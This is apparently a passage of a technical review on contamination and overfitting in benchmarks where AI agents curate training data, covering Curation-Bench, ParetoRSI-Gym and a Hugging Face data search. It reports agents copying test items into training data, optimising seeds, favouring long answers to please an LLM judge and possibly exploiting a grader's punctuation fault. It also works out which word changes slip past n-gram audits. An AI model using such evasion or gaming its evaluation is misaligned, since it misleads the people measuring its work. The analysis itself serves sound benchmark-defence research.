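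Eight of the 12 flags for Opus 4.6 concerned HumanEval, on which it had only 12 runs, and none of the 12 flags involved the base model SmolLM3-3B. If each flag represents one run, Opus 4.6 contaminated eight of its nine HumanEval runs with the other three base models. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents may decide when to cheat based on how trainable a base model seems. But if the 12 flags fell at random, one of the four base models would have no flags about 9% of the time, so SmolLM3-3B's lack of flags could be due to chance.

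The judge can err in both directions, as Rank and colleagues acknowledge, and they give no error rates. It reads an agent's code, so it can catch the CodeFeedback problem only with knowledge of what that data set contains. Its instructions also conflict, because they forbid any data whose overlap with the test is unclear but call for a verdict of no contamination whenever the arguments against contamination outweigh those for it. An undercount seems more likely than an overcount, because few agents hiding a copied test will label it as openly as MiniMax M2.5 did.

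### Where practice ends and leakage begins

The judge's instructions allow an agent to look at test questions, but Rank and colleagues count training data built from test failures as contamination. In ParetoRSI-Gym, where agents gather data from Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues show agents the visible questions and the model's wrong answers, and encourage them to reason about where the model falls short. They call this "the intended use". An agent that bases its training data on test failures could therefore break the rules of one benchmark while following those of the other.

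The two rules make sense given how each benchmark computes its final score. ParetoRSI-Gym uses a held-out benchmark, so fitting the training set to the visible questions doesn't directly raise the score, whereas PostTrainBench uses the same benchmark that the agent has been consulting.

Strictly speaking, any use of test failures is leakage, but banning it all would also rule out ordinary error analysis, which is how people usually find out what data a model needs. A more practical rule is to allow new examples that would be just as useful if the organisers replaced the test with other questions of the same kind.

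Suppose the model fails on the test question "A train leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 11:15. How long is the journey?" An agent that writes 200 varied problems about elapsed time is giving the model practice, while one that adds the same question with "bus" in place of "train" is copying the test. Adding 200 versions of the train question with different times is harder to classify. These versions teach the model to subtract times, but only in the test's wording, so it may do less well on a question about how long a film lasts.

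Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) turned this criterion into an experiment in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, on copies of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves, scoring each as a percentage. Some copies were exact, and others were semantic duplicates, which have the same content in different words, such as a murder mystery retold from the same clues. A stronger model supplied the worked solutions.

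| Benchmark | Copies in training | Before | Copied half | Other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 |
| MuSR | Reworded | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 |
| MBPP (short programs) | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| MBPP | Reworded | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 |

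Training on exact copies of half the MBPP problems raised the model's score by 17 points on that half and by only two on the other, so the model had mostly memorised answers. When the same was done with MuSR, scores on both halves rose by about 21 points. The model had learned something from the copies that helped it with the uncopied questions, although any sensible rule would forbid using them. This learning was narrow, since the model's score on TrueDetective, another mystery benchmark, hardly moved.

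Copying test items doesn't always produce a false gain, and organisers can't tell in advance when it will. They therefore have good reason to forbid copying outright and to use the comparison between halves only to estimate how much a leak distorted the scores.

A second experiment is closer to the conditions of a data-curation benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 10,000 clean examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by reworded versions of 125 mysteries, four per mystery. The clean model scored 50.0%. The contaminated model scored 66.4% on the 125 mysteries and 54.4% on the other half. With so few questions, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so only the smaller difference could be noise. Replacing 5% of the examples produced about a third of the improvement that perfect memorisation of those mysteries would have produced. The same experiment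 with Qwen3-8B gave a smaller gain of 12 points and noisier results.

### A text audit, step by step

Most audits look for shared text. The one in Curation-Bench, as Kang and colleagues describe it, compares a submission with the questions and answers of the eight tests in four steps:

1. It joins each question to its answer in one string, changes the string to lower case, removes the punctuation and collapses repeated spaces.
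2. It computes a SHA-256 hash of each string. Identical strings have identical hashes, so the audit can find exact copies by looking up each hash in a list made from the tests.
3. It cuts each string into overlapping runs of eight words, called 8-grams, and counts two strings as near-duplicates if their 8-grams overlap with a similarity of at least 0.8.
4. It computes an exact-match rate and a near-duplicate rate for each test. An exact rate of 5% or a near-duplicate rate of 10% triggers a warning. At 10% and 20%, the agent has to revise the data before it can submit.

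For example, a test item might read, "What is the total price shown on the blue sign? Twelve dollars." After the first step, it has 12 words, which form 12 − 8 + 1 = 5 overlapping 8-grams.

| Change in the training copy | Exact match? | 8-grams that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Different capitals or punctuation | Yes | 5 of 5 |
| "dollars" becomes "USD" | No | 4 of 5 |
| "price" becomes "cost" | No | 0 of 5 |

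Replacing "price" breaks all five 8-grams because each one contains the fifth to eighth words, and "price" is among them. The audit would treat the reworded item as wholly new, even though its meaning and answer are the same. With "USD" at the end, four of the test item's five 8-grams survive. The similarity is exactly 0.8 if the audit divides by those five, but only 0.67 if it divides by the six different 8-grams in the two strings combined. Kang and colleagues don't specify which calculation the audit uses.

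Longer items are harder to disguise. A string of n words has n − 7 overlapping 8-grams, and a single change well inside it breaks eight of them, which leaves a share of

(n − 15) / (n − 7).

This reaches 0.8 only when n reaches 47. In a shorter text, one changed word in the middle hides a copy, even under the more generous similarity measure. Questions about pictures are often much shorter. "What colour is the bus? Red" has six words and therefore no 8-grams, so only the exact match can catch it.

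The audit can also raise a false alarm on that short item. Because it compares only text, it would treat an identically worded training question about a different red bus as an exact copy. It would also miss a training example that paired the test's own photograph with a newly worded question.

It is also unclear whether agents can skip the audit. Kang and colleagues' project page says that the harness audits every submission before training. Their paper's appendix, however, says that an agent "may run" the audit, and it lists only the columns and the number of rows as conditions that the harness enforces at submission. Running the audit automatically is safer, because an agent that has copied test items has no reason to run an optional check.

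### How much could slip under the thresholds

Kang and colleagues call the two rates "per-benchmark" but do not say what they are fractions of. A 5% exact rate could mean that 5% of a test's questions appear in the submission, or that 5% of the submitted examples match the test. In a submission of 10,000 examples, the second reading allows far more copying.

The gain in score from copied items is roughly

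gain = c × m × (100 − s).

Here c is the share of the test that the agent copied, s is the score without any copies, and m is the fraction of the possible improvement that the model achieves on the copied questions. This fraction is 1 if the model memorises them all, and it was about one third in the experiment with 10,000 examples. One value for s is 31.9, the average score of random draws in Curation-Bench. The table gives the most an agent could gain on a test of 1,000 questions without triggering a warning.

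| What the rate is a share of | Warning line | Copies just below it | Gain if m = 1 | Gain if m = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 5% exact | 49 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Test questions | 10% near-duplicate | 99 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| Submitted examples | 5% exact | 499 | 34.0 | 11.3 |
| Submitted examples | 10% near-duplicate | 999 | 68.0 | 22.7 |

An agent could match Claude Code's 1.8-point lead over the average random draw by submitting a random draw that includes copies of 2.6% of each test, if the model memorised them fully, or about 8% if m is one third. Either amount could avoid a warning under both readings of the rates, though at 8% some of the copies would have to be slightly altered. Warnings don't block a submission, so the practical limits are higher than those in the table. If the rates are shares of the submission, slightly altered copies of nearly every question in eight such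 tests would fit into 7,992 of the 10,000 rows.

These figures are rough because the value of one third comes from a single experiment with a different model and four reworded copies per question, and because the formula treats all eight scores as percentages of correct answers. There is no sign that Claude Code's lead came from copying. Its sessions mostly changed how many examples to draw from each source, which is much too blunt a method to pick out test questions. But the audit can't rule out copying, because its thresholds are too loose when the agents differ by only a point or two.

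Perhaps the thresholds are high because short, common questions produce so many coincidental matches. Removing every matching row would work better than allowing a certain rate of matches. The agent would lose a few harmless examples about red buses, but no exact copies of test items would remain.

### What other checks miss

ParetoRSI-Gym rejects any row that shares a run of 13 words with a visible or held-out test item. If a copy of a 40-word question has one word changed in the middle, it keeps 25 of the original's 33 runs of 8 words, or 76%, so it passes the Curation-Bench rule. It also keeps 15 runs of 13 words, so ParetoRSI-Gym rejects it. However, a 12-word item contains no run of 13 words, so an unaltered copy can pass the ParetoRSI-Gym rule unless the harness treats short items separately. An agent could also get the 40-word question past this rule by changing the 13th, 26th and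 39th words.

Comparing embeddings can find copies with entirely different wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the embeddings of benchmark problems with those of all the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 and 1% of its pre-training data, then had a language model check the closest matches. They found semantic duplicates of 77.5% of the problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, and of every problem in MBPP, although Olmo's developers had already tried to remove test items from the data.

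Similarity alone isn't reliable enough to use as a filter. When Spiesberger and colleagues sampled from the closest 0.1% of matches for an MBPP problem, only about 40 in 100 were true duplicates, so removing everything that close would discard more legitimate data than copies. A narrow search, however, misses many duplicates. When they checked only the single closest match for each CodeForces problem, they found duplicates for 28.4% of the problems, down from 77.5% with the full search. They expect that the full search also missed many.

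The MBPP result also raises the question of what should count as a copy. The test consists of beginners' programming exercises, and thousands of people have independently written equivalent ones. A harness that removed every semantic duplicate would remove much of what a beginner needs to practise. For tests like this, measuring how much the duplicates help, as the experiment with two halves does, may be better than trying to remove them.

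Simpler failures still happen. About half of the ZebraLogic puzzles appear word for word in the data used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, even though its developers report ZebraLogic scores. An exact-match check would have found these copies, but such a check is useful only if developers run it on every data set and against every test.

If a test includes images, an audit needs to compare those too. A common technique shrinks each image to a small grid of light and dark squares and compares the grids. This can match a photograph to a resized or compressed copy, but it may miss a cropped or mirrored one, and it can confuse two pages of plain text. A match doesn't prove leakage, because a different question about the same photograph may be legitimate training data, so the question and image have to be judged together.

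Language models can make that kind of judgement, even about rewritten text, but checking every pair takes a lot of compute. Even with only the 100 closest training examples for each of 8,000 test questions, a judge would have to compare 800,000 pairs. The practical approach is to run fast text matching first, then use embeddings to find candidates, and have the judge check only those.

Another precaution is a canary string, a random identifier that organisers put in every copy of a test. An evaluator can check a finished model by comparing the probability it assigns to the canary with the probabilities it assigns to random identifiers of the same length (tianpan.co, 2026). A harness that has the training data can search for the string directly. Both methods detect only careless copying, because an agent that takes the questions and answers will usually omit the string.

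*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (Fu, Uzuner and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for detecting contamination and tests the assumptions behind them. Detection is hardest when outsiders have only the finished model and must infer what it was trained on. In a data-curation benchmark, the harness has the training set, so organisers should keep it and search it directly. If they later discover a new kind of copying, they can recheck old submissions.

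If the organisers write the test questions after the agent has submitted its data, the agent cannot have copied them, so much of this searching is unnecessary. However, the new questions have to match the old ones in difficulty, and writing them for every round would be slow and expensive. A new question may still closely resemble an old one, especially in subjects with standard exercises.

### Why a fixed pool is safer

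When every agent selects from the same fixed pool, the organisers can search it for test items once, before any agent starts. Because they don't have to repeat the search for each submission, it is practical to use embeddings, image matching and a language-model judge. Each agent can then submit a list of row numbers, as entrants did in DataComp, and the harness can assemble the training set from that list, so no outside text or images can get in.

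This matters for Curation-Bench, where agents submit a complete data set. Its appendix lists two conditions that the harness enforces, and neither is a check that each row came from the pool. A list of row numbers would show this without anyone having to interpret the agent's code.

A fixed pool still has to be free of test items, because selection can concentrate any that remain. If 200 test items were left among the 665,298 examples in the Curation-Bench pool, a random draw of 10,000 would include about three of them. A policy that picks the examples most similar to the test questions might include all 200, even if the agent never intended to cheat. If the eight tests had 1,000 questions each and the model memorised all 200 items, the average score would rise by about 1.7 points, which is almost all of Claude Code's lead.

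Rewriting removes the main protection of a fixed pool, because the agent can now introduce new text. In the rewriting version of Curation-Bench, the agent samples five to 15 wrong answers from each test after every evaluation, works out what went wrong, and has a second model rewrite training examples to address it. The agent therefore sees test questions and can have them rephrased, and the audit can miss a question with one word changed. The second model may also have memorised public tests and reproduce parts of them unprompted. Kang and colleagues list examples too close to the evaluation as a common agent failure, and recommend both hidden tests and contamination checks. The gains they report from rewriting may well be genuine, but a text audit can't establish that.

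ParetoRSI-Gym handles rewritten data more strictly. An agent that alters a row must register the new version with the identifier of the original, and the harness separately counts text that the agent wrote from scratch. A reviewer can then compare each rewrite with its source to see what the agent added, but these records do not prevent an agent from putting a reworded test question into a rewrite.

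Test items are hardest to keep out of the training data when agents can search the web freely. Wang and colleagues block the Hugging Face repositories that publish the visible tests, withhold the answer key, and log a violation whenever a search contains text from a visible test question. They also record the repository, split and row number of everything an agent downloads. A list of blocked repositories cannot cover every mirror or data set derived from a test, so the 13-word check has to catch the test items that get past it. A list of approved sources would be safer if someone had checked those sources for test items, but it would also stop agents from finding good data that the organisers had overlooked.

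Agents are unlikely to notice test items in their training data, since they can train on the data without reading it. In 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged, the agent did not open a single full row, although a round's training set could hold up to 40,000 entries.

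## Fitting the data to repeated feedback

An agent can raise its score on a visible benchmark without copying any test questions, by submitting many data sets and keeping the one that scored best. Each score carries some information about the particular test questions, the random seed and the grader. After ten rounds, the best-scoring data set may have won partly because of its quality and partly because it happened to suit those questions, that seed and that grader.

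An undeserved gain of this kind can have three sources. One is luck, in which case the gain disappears when someone repeats the run with a new seed. Another is specialisation, where the data reliably improve the model on the visible benchmark but not on other tests of the same skill. The third arises when a language model grades the answers, since the trained model may have learned a style or length that this grader scores more highly.

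### The best of ten equal runs

Suppose an agent has no skill, and each round's score is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected value of the highest of n scores is

E(best of n) = μ + cₙσ,

where cₙ is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

Random selection in Curation-Bench scores 31.9 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the best of ten random draws should score about 31.9 + 1.54 × 0.3 = 32.4. The actual best was 32.5. An agent's result is the best score of its session, so an agent that only changed the seed would seem to beat the average random draw by half a point.

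Kang and colleagues therefore also compare agents with the best random run. By that standard, Kimi K2.5 gained 0.3 points instead of 0.9. Its weakest session peaked at 32.2, slightly below the expected best of ten random draws.

With 50 rounds, the expected best score rises to 32.6, so the control should be the best of 50 random draws. The increase is only 0.2 points because cₙ grows slowly. Selection alone would account for a small part of the improvement that Kang and colleagues saw in longer sessions.

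The average of all ten rounds is a useful check, since nobody has picked a winner from it. The next table gives this average for five published sessions, with a rough estimate of the luck in each best round:

luck ≈ (noise variance / variance between rounds) × (best − average)

The noise variance is 0.3², from the random draws. The rest of the variance between rounds presumably reflects real differences between policies.

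| Session | Average round | Standard deviation | Best round | Estimated luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, task only | 33.1 | 0.53 | 33.7 | 0.2 |
| Codex, task only | 32.8 | 0.48 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Code, list of strategies | 32.9 | 0.53 | 34.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude Code, paper summaries | 32.8 | 0.55 | 33.7 | 0.3 |
| Claude Code, self-research | 32.5 | 0.56 | 33.3 | 0.2 |

All five averages are above 31.9, so the agents seem to choose better than chance, but the random draws that began these sessions also scored higher, between 32.2 and 32.5. A lucky default seed in the starter script or slightly different conditions could explain this. The average round of the self-research session was no better than those draws, although its best round looked like a clear success.

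The estimates of luck may also be too low. Codex found a mixture that scored 33.27, then apparently ran it twice more with other seeds and got 32.40 and 32.11. In the self-research session, a policy's score fell from 33.12 to 32.32 when Claude Code changed its seed. Some decline is expected, because agents rerun policies that have just scored well. But drops this large suggest that the noise is closer to 0.5, which would mean luck accounts for most of each peak.

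Claude Code recorded the drop as "seed variance confirmed" and then proposed to test whether higher seed numbers give better draws, though there is no reason they should. Kang and colleagues list optimising seeds among the common failures of agents without guidance.

### Gains that repeat but do not carry over

Rerunning an experiment doesn't expose specialisation. *cua-speedrun* (2026) gives an example from outside data curation, involving agents that operate computers. A coding agent had the results of six models and looked for a way to estimate a model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. The evaluation fitted each proposed method to five models and measured the error on the sixth, leaving out each model in turn, then gave the agent the resulting error.

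Across 34 methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. For a seventh model, which the agent never saw, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had fitted its method to the six models it could see, without improving it for a new one. A single held-out model is a small test, but a general improvement of that size should have reduced the error there at least slightly.

Curation-Bench has no held-out benchmark, so its scores can't show how much of an agent's lead comes from specialising in the eight tests it uses. But a policy such as "2,500 examples from COCO and 1,875 from each other source" has only a few adjustable numbers, so it has little room to encode the quirks of individual questions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies this compression argument to research agents. A short policy can still favour the general format of the eight tests.

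Grading by a language model adds another risk. Curation-Bench uses Qwen3.5-27B to grade answers that need judgement. In three sessions, Claude Code tried favouring training examples with the longest responses. The table compares each attempt with the round before it.

| Session | LLaVA-Bench (open-ended conversation) | HallusionBench (visual illusions) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 37.3 → 41.5 | 30.0 → 27.1 | 33.06 → 32.88 |
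| List of strategies | 38.7 → 41.5 | 30.0 → 27.8 | 33.14 → 33.06 |
| Paper summaries | 33.6 → 38.7 | 31.7 → 26.9 | 32.18 → 32.09 |

The conversation score rose by three to five points every time, while the illusion score fell by two to five. Longer answers may be more helpful in conversation, or the judge may score them higher regardless of how helpful they are. To find out, the organisers could ask people to compare answers of similar length, or regrade the answers with a judge from another developer.

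The benchmark averages eight tests, so a four-point gain on one adds only half a point to the overall score, which was too little to make this tactic worthwhile. If the judge's score had been the whole benchmark, the agent would have had a strong incentive to continue.

### Rationing what the scores reveal

Statisticians studied repeated use of a test set long before AI agents were doing it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated the problem using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, and put half in a holdout set.

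The simulated analyst kept measurements whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both the training and holdout sets and was not too small. It then combined the 500 most strongly correlated into a simple vote. This classifier was over 63% accurate on both sets, although no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50% on such data. The analyst had used the holdout only to check measurements one at a time, but together those checks fitted the classifier to the holdout.

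Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the holdout set. For each query, it compares the training score with the holdout score. If the two agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they disagree, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, and it stops answering queries when the budget runs out.

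Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer given within the budget is close to the true value. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of that size.

The proof is very conservative. Its constants require about 41 million holdout examples to keep ten answers within five percentage points at 95% confidence, with a budget of ten. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with 10,000 examples and looser settings. For a ten-round session, its design is therefore more useful than its guarantee. A harness could show the agent its score on practice questions and use a hidden set only to check that the scores on both sets agree.

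A competition needs less than this, because entrants mostly want to know whether they have beaten their own best score. The algorithm in *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) releases a new score only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A practical version sets the margin from the per-question differences between the new submission and the previous best.

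On an ordinary leaderboard with n test items, k submissions can inflate the best score in proportion to √(k/n). An entrant can do this by submitting sets of random answers, keeping those that score better than half, and submitting their majority vote. With the Ladder, the error in the best reported score is at most of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), however the entrant chooses the submissions. Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies √(k/n) by ten but the Ladder's bound by only 1.4. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the data-science platform Kaggle, the rankings barely changed.

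With a margin of 0.3 points, the Ladder would have shown Claude Code a score of 33.06 for the first five rounds of its task-only session and 33.63 for the last five. The agent would not have been tempted by the tiny later gains, but it also would not have learned that adding text-only conversations cut its score by a full point, which is useful to know with only ten rounds.

The Ladder's protection weakens if one entrant has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives a bound in which the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel agent sessions that share their findings are equivalent to extra accounts.

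Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument, based on counting bits. If an agent has received b bits of feedback, it can be in at most 2ᵇ different situations, so there are at most 2ᵇ data sets it might submit next. A bound that covers all of these also covers the one it chooses. For a test of 2,000 questions, the score of the tenth submission is within the following distance of the true value with 95% probability:

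| Feedback from the first nine rounds | Bits | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 points |
| Better or not better | 9 | 5.0 points |
| Exact score | 99 | 13.4 points |

Real errors are usually much smaller than these limits, but the comparison still shows why coarse feedback is safer and why returning eight separate scores reveals more than returning their average.

All these guarantees concern the difference between scores on the test questions and scores on other questions from the same source. A model that has learned the benchmark's answer format will also do well on new questions in that format, so neither algorithm would count this as an error.

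### ParetoRSI-Gym and its held-out tests

ParetoRSI-Gym, released in October 2026, covers mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code, with 150 to 200 visible questions in each. Wang and colleagues take their reported results from held-out tests, and in their instructions to the agent they call the visible questions a "feedback instrument, not the final exam".

Three agents worked on three base models, Qwen3-4B, Ministral-3-3B and Olmo-3-7B, for five rounds of about 30 minutes each. Wang and colleagues used three training seeds per base model for Claude Code (with Opus 5) and Codex (with GPT-5.6 Sol), and one for the open-source CheetahClaw (with DeepSeek V4 Flash). In each case they took the model with the best visible average and scored it on the held-out tests. Averaged over subjects and base models, the held-out score rose 2.3 points with Claude Code and 0.6 with Codex, and fell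 0.3 with CheetahClaw.

Most of Claude Code's 2.3-point average gain comes from two of the fifteen combinations of subject and base model. On Ministral, medicine rose by 14.8 points and code by 12.6, which together contribute 1.8 points to the average. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the medical gain to answer format, because untrained Ministral often fails to end its answer with an option letter. Mathematics fell by more than four points on both Qwen and Ministral.

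A person selected much better training data for Ministral from the entries an agent had downloaded. This raised the model's mathematics score from 38.9% to 65.7% and put its average over the five subjects 6.9 points above the best agent's. On the other two base models, the person's and the best agent's scores were within a point of each other.

The visible scores did help to identify good models. Claude Code's last-round models gained only 1.0 point on the held-out tests, which used questions the agent had never seen. Choosing models by visible score instead added another 1.3 points for Claude Code and 0.3 for Codex.

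In seven of the nine configurations, the best visible round came before the last, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a failure to keep improving. But if all five rounds were equally good, the best would still come before the last four times out of five, or in 7.2 of nine configurations on average, so the count is not evidence of either progress or decline.

Wang and colleagues also report that returning one model for all five subjects scores an average of 2.0 points lower per subject than taking each subject's best round. That comparison chooses the best rounds by their held-out scores, so the gap also includes selection luck. Scores on single subjects mostly varied by one to three points between seeds. With that much variation, the best of five equally good rounds would score 1.2 to 3.5 points above average by chance, so the true difference could be close to zero.

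It is harder to judge how closely visible and held-out gains agree. *FML-bench* (2026), a study of research agents, subtracts the held-out gain from the visible gain and treats a positive difference as overfitting. Wang and colleagues plot both gains for Codex on Qwen and find that they move in the same direction. In code, the visible score stayed within three points of its starting value while the held-out score rose by as much as 11 points, which is the opposite of overfitting. Over three seeds, however, the models chosen by visible score averaged 1.2 points below the starting value on that held-out test, with a standard deviation of 6.9. Results from one agent on one base model are also weak evidence for the general claim that visible gains carry over to held-out tests.

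In four of the five subjects, the held-out questions come from the same benchmark as the visible ones, so they can expose data fitted to particular questions but not data fitted to the benchmark's style. Only code uses a different benchmark, with MBPP+ visible and HumanEval+ held out.

According to the instructions given to agents, teaching an answer format will gain them nothing on the held-out tests, but the medical result on Ministral contradicts this. In finance, Claude Code noticed that the visible questions had ten options and looked for ten-option economics questions with worked reasoning. The visible score on Olmo rose from 18.8% to 26.0% over three rounds. The model may have learned economics or become better at questions of that form, and it is impossible to determine which from a held-out set drawn from the same ten-option benchmark.

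### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions from the same benchmark | Luck in the search, and fitting to particular questions | Fitting to the format or the judge | Fewer questions for feedback |
| A different held-out benchmark | Fitting to the format as well | Preferences of a shared judge | Finding a test of the same skill |
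| Coarser or fewer scores | Some information about the test | Luck, and fitting to the format | A less informed search |
| A fixed training seed | The option of trying several training seeds | The luck of that seed | Almost none |
| Repeated training runs | Most of the luck | Specialisation of every kind | More computation |
| A final choice before the official test | Selection on official scores | Any earlier fitting, if the questions are the same | None |

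Using a different held-out benchmark does the most to prevent this fitting, and it lets the organisers give generous feedback. Wang and colleagues return the model's individual answers for this reason. Such feedback can be valuable. After Claude Code's first round on Olmo, the mathematics score fell by 20.1 points because the training answers were too short, and the agent repaired the damage in the next round. A "not better" message alone would have given it much less information.

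ParetoRSI-Gym fixes the training seed, but this would not have stopped the agents in Curation-Bench that changed the seed in their own selection scripts. Running every round four times would halve the noise and reduce the expected bonus for the best of ten from 0.46 to 0.23 points, but it would take 40 training runs instead of ten. A method that needs only 13 runs is to let the agent finish its ten rounds, rerun its chosen policy three times with new seeds, and report only the average of those three. This average has no selection bonus because the new runs played no part in the choice.

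The final choice should also be made on its own set of questions. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments with research agents on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions, in which choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap is luck in the test scores, so no method that selects without them could recover all of it. But *AIRA_2* attributes part of it to using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner, which a third set of questions would avoid.

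RSIBench-Data reuses the selection tasks in its official evaluation, so the results do not measure performance on held-out tasks, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. The official evaluation still removes some luck, because the agent has to choose its checkpoint first and the model then answers again in fresh environments. Across 12 settings, official scores differed from the best selection scores by 3.89 points on average, with some higher and some lower. On AIME, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's model rose from 48% to 53%, while Sonnet 5's fell from 56% to 49%. But data fitted to those particular tasks would keep its advantage in both evaluations.

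## When the fixed evaluation is wrong

An agent can also fit its data to a mistake in the scorer. Locking the scorer prevents tampering, but it leaves in place any mistakes the organisers missed. If a locked parser rejects "1,250" because of the comma, the agent can raise the score by removing commas from the training answers. This breaks no rule, but it doesn't make the model better at arithmetic.

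Such faults are common. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) cites audits that often found brittle or incomplete answer-checking programs in widely used agent benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's audit of 168 benchmarks. Removing the faulty tasks changed model rankings and raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.

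A constant fault in the evaluation affects every submission, but it leaves comparisons intact only if it lowers every score by the same number of points. In a large data-only search at the AI company Hugging Face, the loss varied between submissions.

### Nineteen trainings at Hugging Face

In *Autoresearch for Data*, Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, running on Opus 5, a budget of 11,000 hours on H100 processors to find a better training mixture for a vision-language model of about 2 billion parameters. They kept the same model, trainer, evaluation and training length (16,050 weight updates) throughout. Seven training runs failed, and the 19 that finished took about 38 hours each on eight processors, using about 5,800 processor-hours in total.

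The starting pool was FineVision, the team's collection of 24.2 million examples from 185 sources. The agent could filter examples, set each source's share, divide training into stages, repeat examples and import outside data. It could also use another model, Gemma 4 31B, to write new questions about images. The agent wrote its choices in a recipe file, which a fixed program turned into a list of row addresses for the trainer.

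Every half hour, a timer checked for finished or failed jobs. When it found one, it started a new agent session limited to two hours. The agent read the logbook and earlier results, analysed the new ones, and could queue further work. The project took 64 of these rounds.

The agent mostly rearranged existing data. It made 29 imports but never started a large job to write new questions. It had calculated that a day of such work on eight processors would cover about 57,000 images, or 0.6% of a training list with 9.65 million rows. Drugov and colleagues consider that decision short-sighted, since several large jobs might have produced enough data to matter.

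The baseline model was trained for the same number of updates on all of FineVision's sources, combined and shuffled. It averaged 58.8% over ten benchmarks, and the agent's best run averaged 62.8%, a gain of 4.0 points (6.8% relative). The best run beat the baseline on all ten benchmarks, but only after the team repaired a grader.

### Correct answers marked wrong

One of the ten benchmarks, ScienceQA, has 4,241 multiple-choice questions from school subjects. The agent noticed that many rejected replies began with the correct letter, and suspected that the explanations after the letter were lowering the model's score. It tried to correct this by changing the training data. In one run, it restricted the last 12% of training to sources in which at least 80% of answers had ten words or fewer. In another, it trained the model first on data with 85% long answers, then on data with 85% short ones.

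For three days the agent got scores that contradicted its theory. It then read the grading code and found that the grader accepted "B" alone, or "B." followed by an explanation on the same line, but rejected "B" followed by a blank line and an explanation.

It checked the other graders and found a related fault in DocVQA and InfoVQA, which ask questions about scanned documents and infographics. Both give partial credit based on edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn the reply into the right answer:

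credit = 1 − edits / length of the longer text

If the right answer is "4", the reply "4." scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, while "university of california" with an unwanted full stop scores 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. The fault therefore lowers the scores of short answers most, and the agent had been training the model to give short answers.

Drugov and colleagues followed the agent's advice and rescored every run, including the baseline. The table shows the ScienceQA scores for the baseline and experiment 5, which had the highest average across the ten benchmarks.

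| ScienceQA grader | Baseline | Experiment 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2% | 64.6% | −4.6 points |
| Repaired | 76.0% | 77.6% | +1.6 points |

The fault had lowered the baseline's score by 6.8 points (about 290 questions) and experiment 5's by 13.0 points (about 550 questions). The code and the questions were the same for both, so the two mixtures had evidently trained the model to format its replies differently. With the original grader, the team would have concluded that its best mixture made the model worse at ScienceQA. The 6.2-point difference changes the ten-benchmark average by 0.6 points, so even with the other graders repaired, the overall lead would have been about 3.4 points instead of 4.0.

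*A real run, a narrow result* (2026), a critique of the project dated five days before the report, indicates that experiment 5 was the run that ended with short answers. If so, the agent's attempt to satisfy the grader lowered the ScienceQA score. Perhaps the model learned to give the letter alone but still added an explanation after a blank line.

The search may also have produced data that exploits the punctuation fault. The appendix to Drugov and colleagues' paper includes a sample contamination report for "depunct-v1", a generated data set of 583,277 pictures. The name suggests that the answers were stripped of punctuation. Training on such data would raise the score under the faulty grader without improving how well the model reads documents.

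### How firm the four points are

Drugov and colleagues report their result on the same ten benchmarks the agent used to choose its experiments, with none held out, and the agent could read the questions. All ten expect a letter, a yes or no, a number or a few words, so training data that teaches the model to answer briefly could raise many of the scores without improving its understanding of images.

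The agent also adjusted the mixture to fit the test questions it read. It read all 2,114 questions in MME Perception, which it had expected to test basic vision, and judged that 1,766 (83.5%) tested recognition of people, places, artworks or written words. In a new recipe, it then cut general questions about pictures from 22% of the mixture to 12%, and captions from 11% to 5%. One source that teaches recognition of ordinary objects fell from 7.9% to 0.85%. This is a reasonable way to raise an MME score, but someone who needs a model to recognise ordinary objects might prefer the old mixture.

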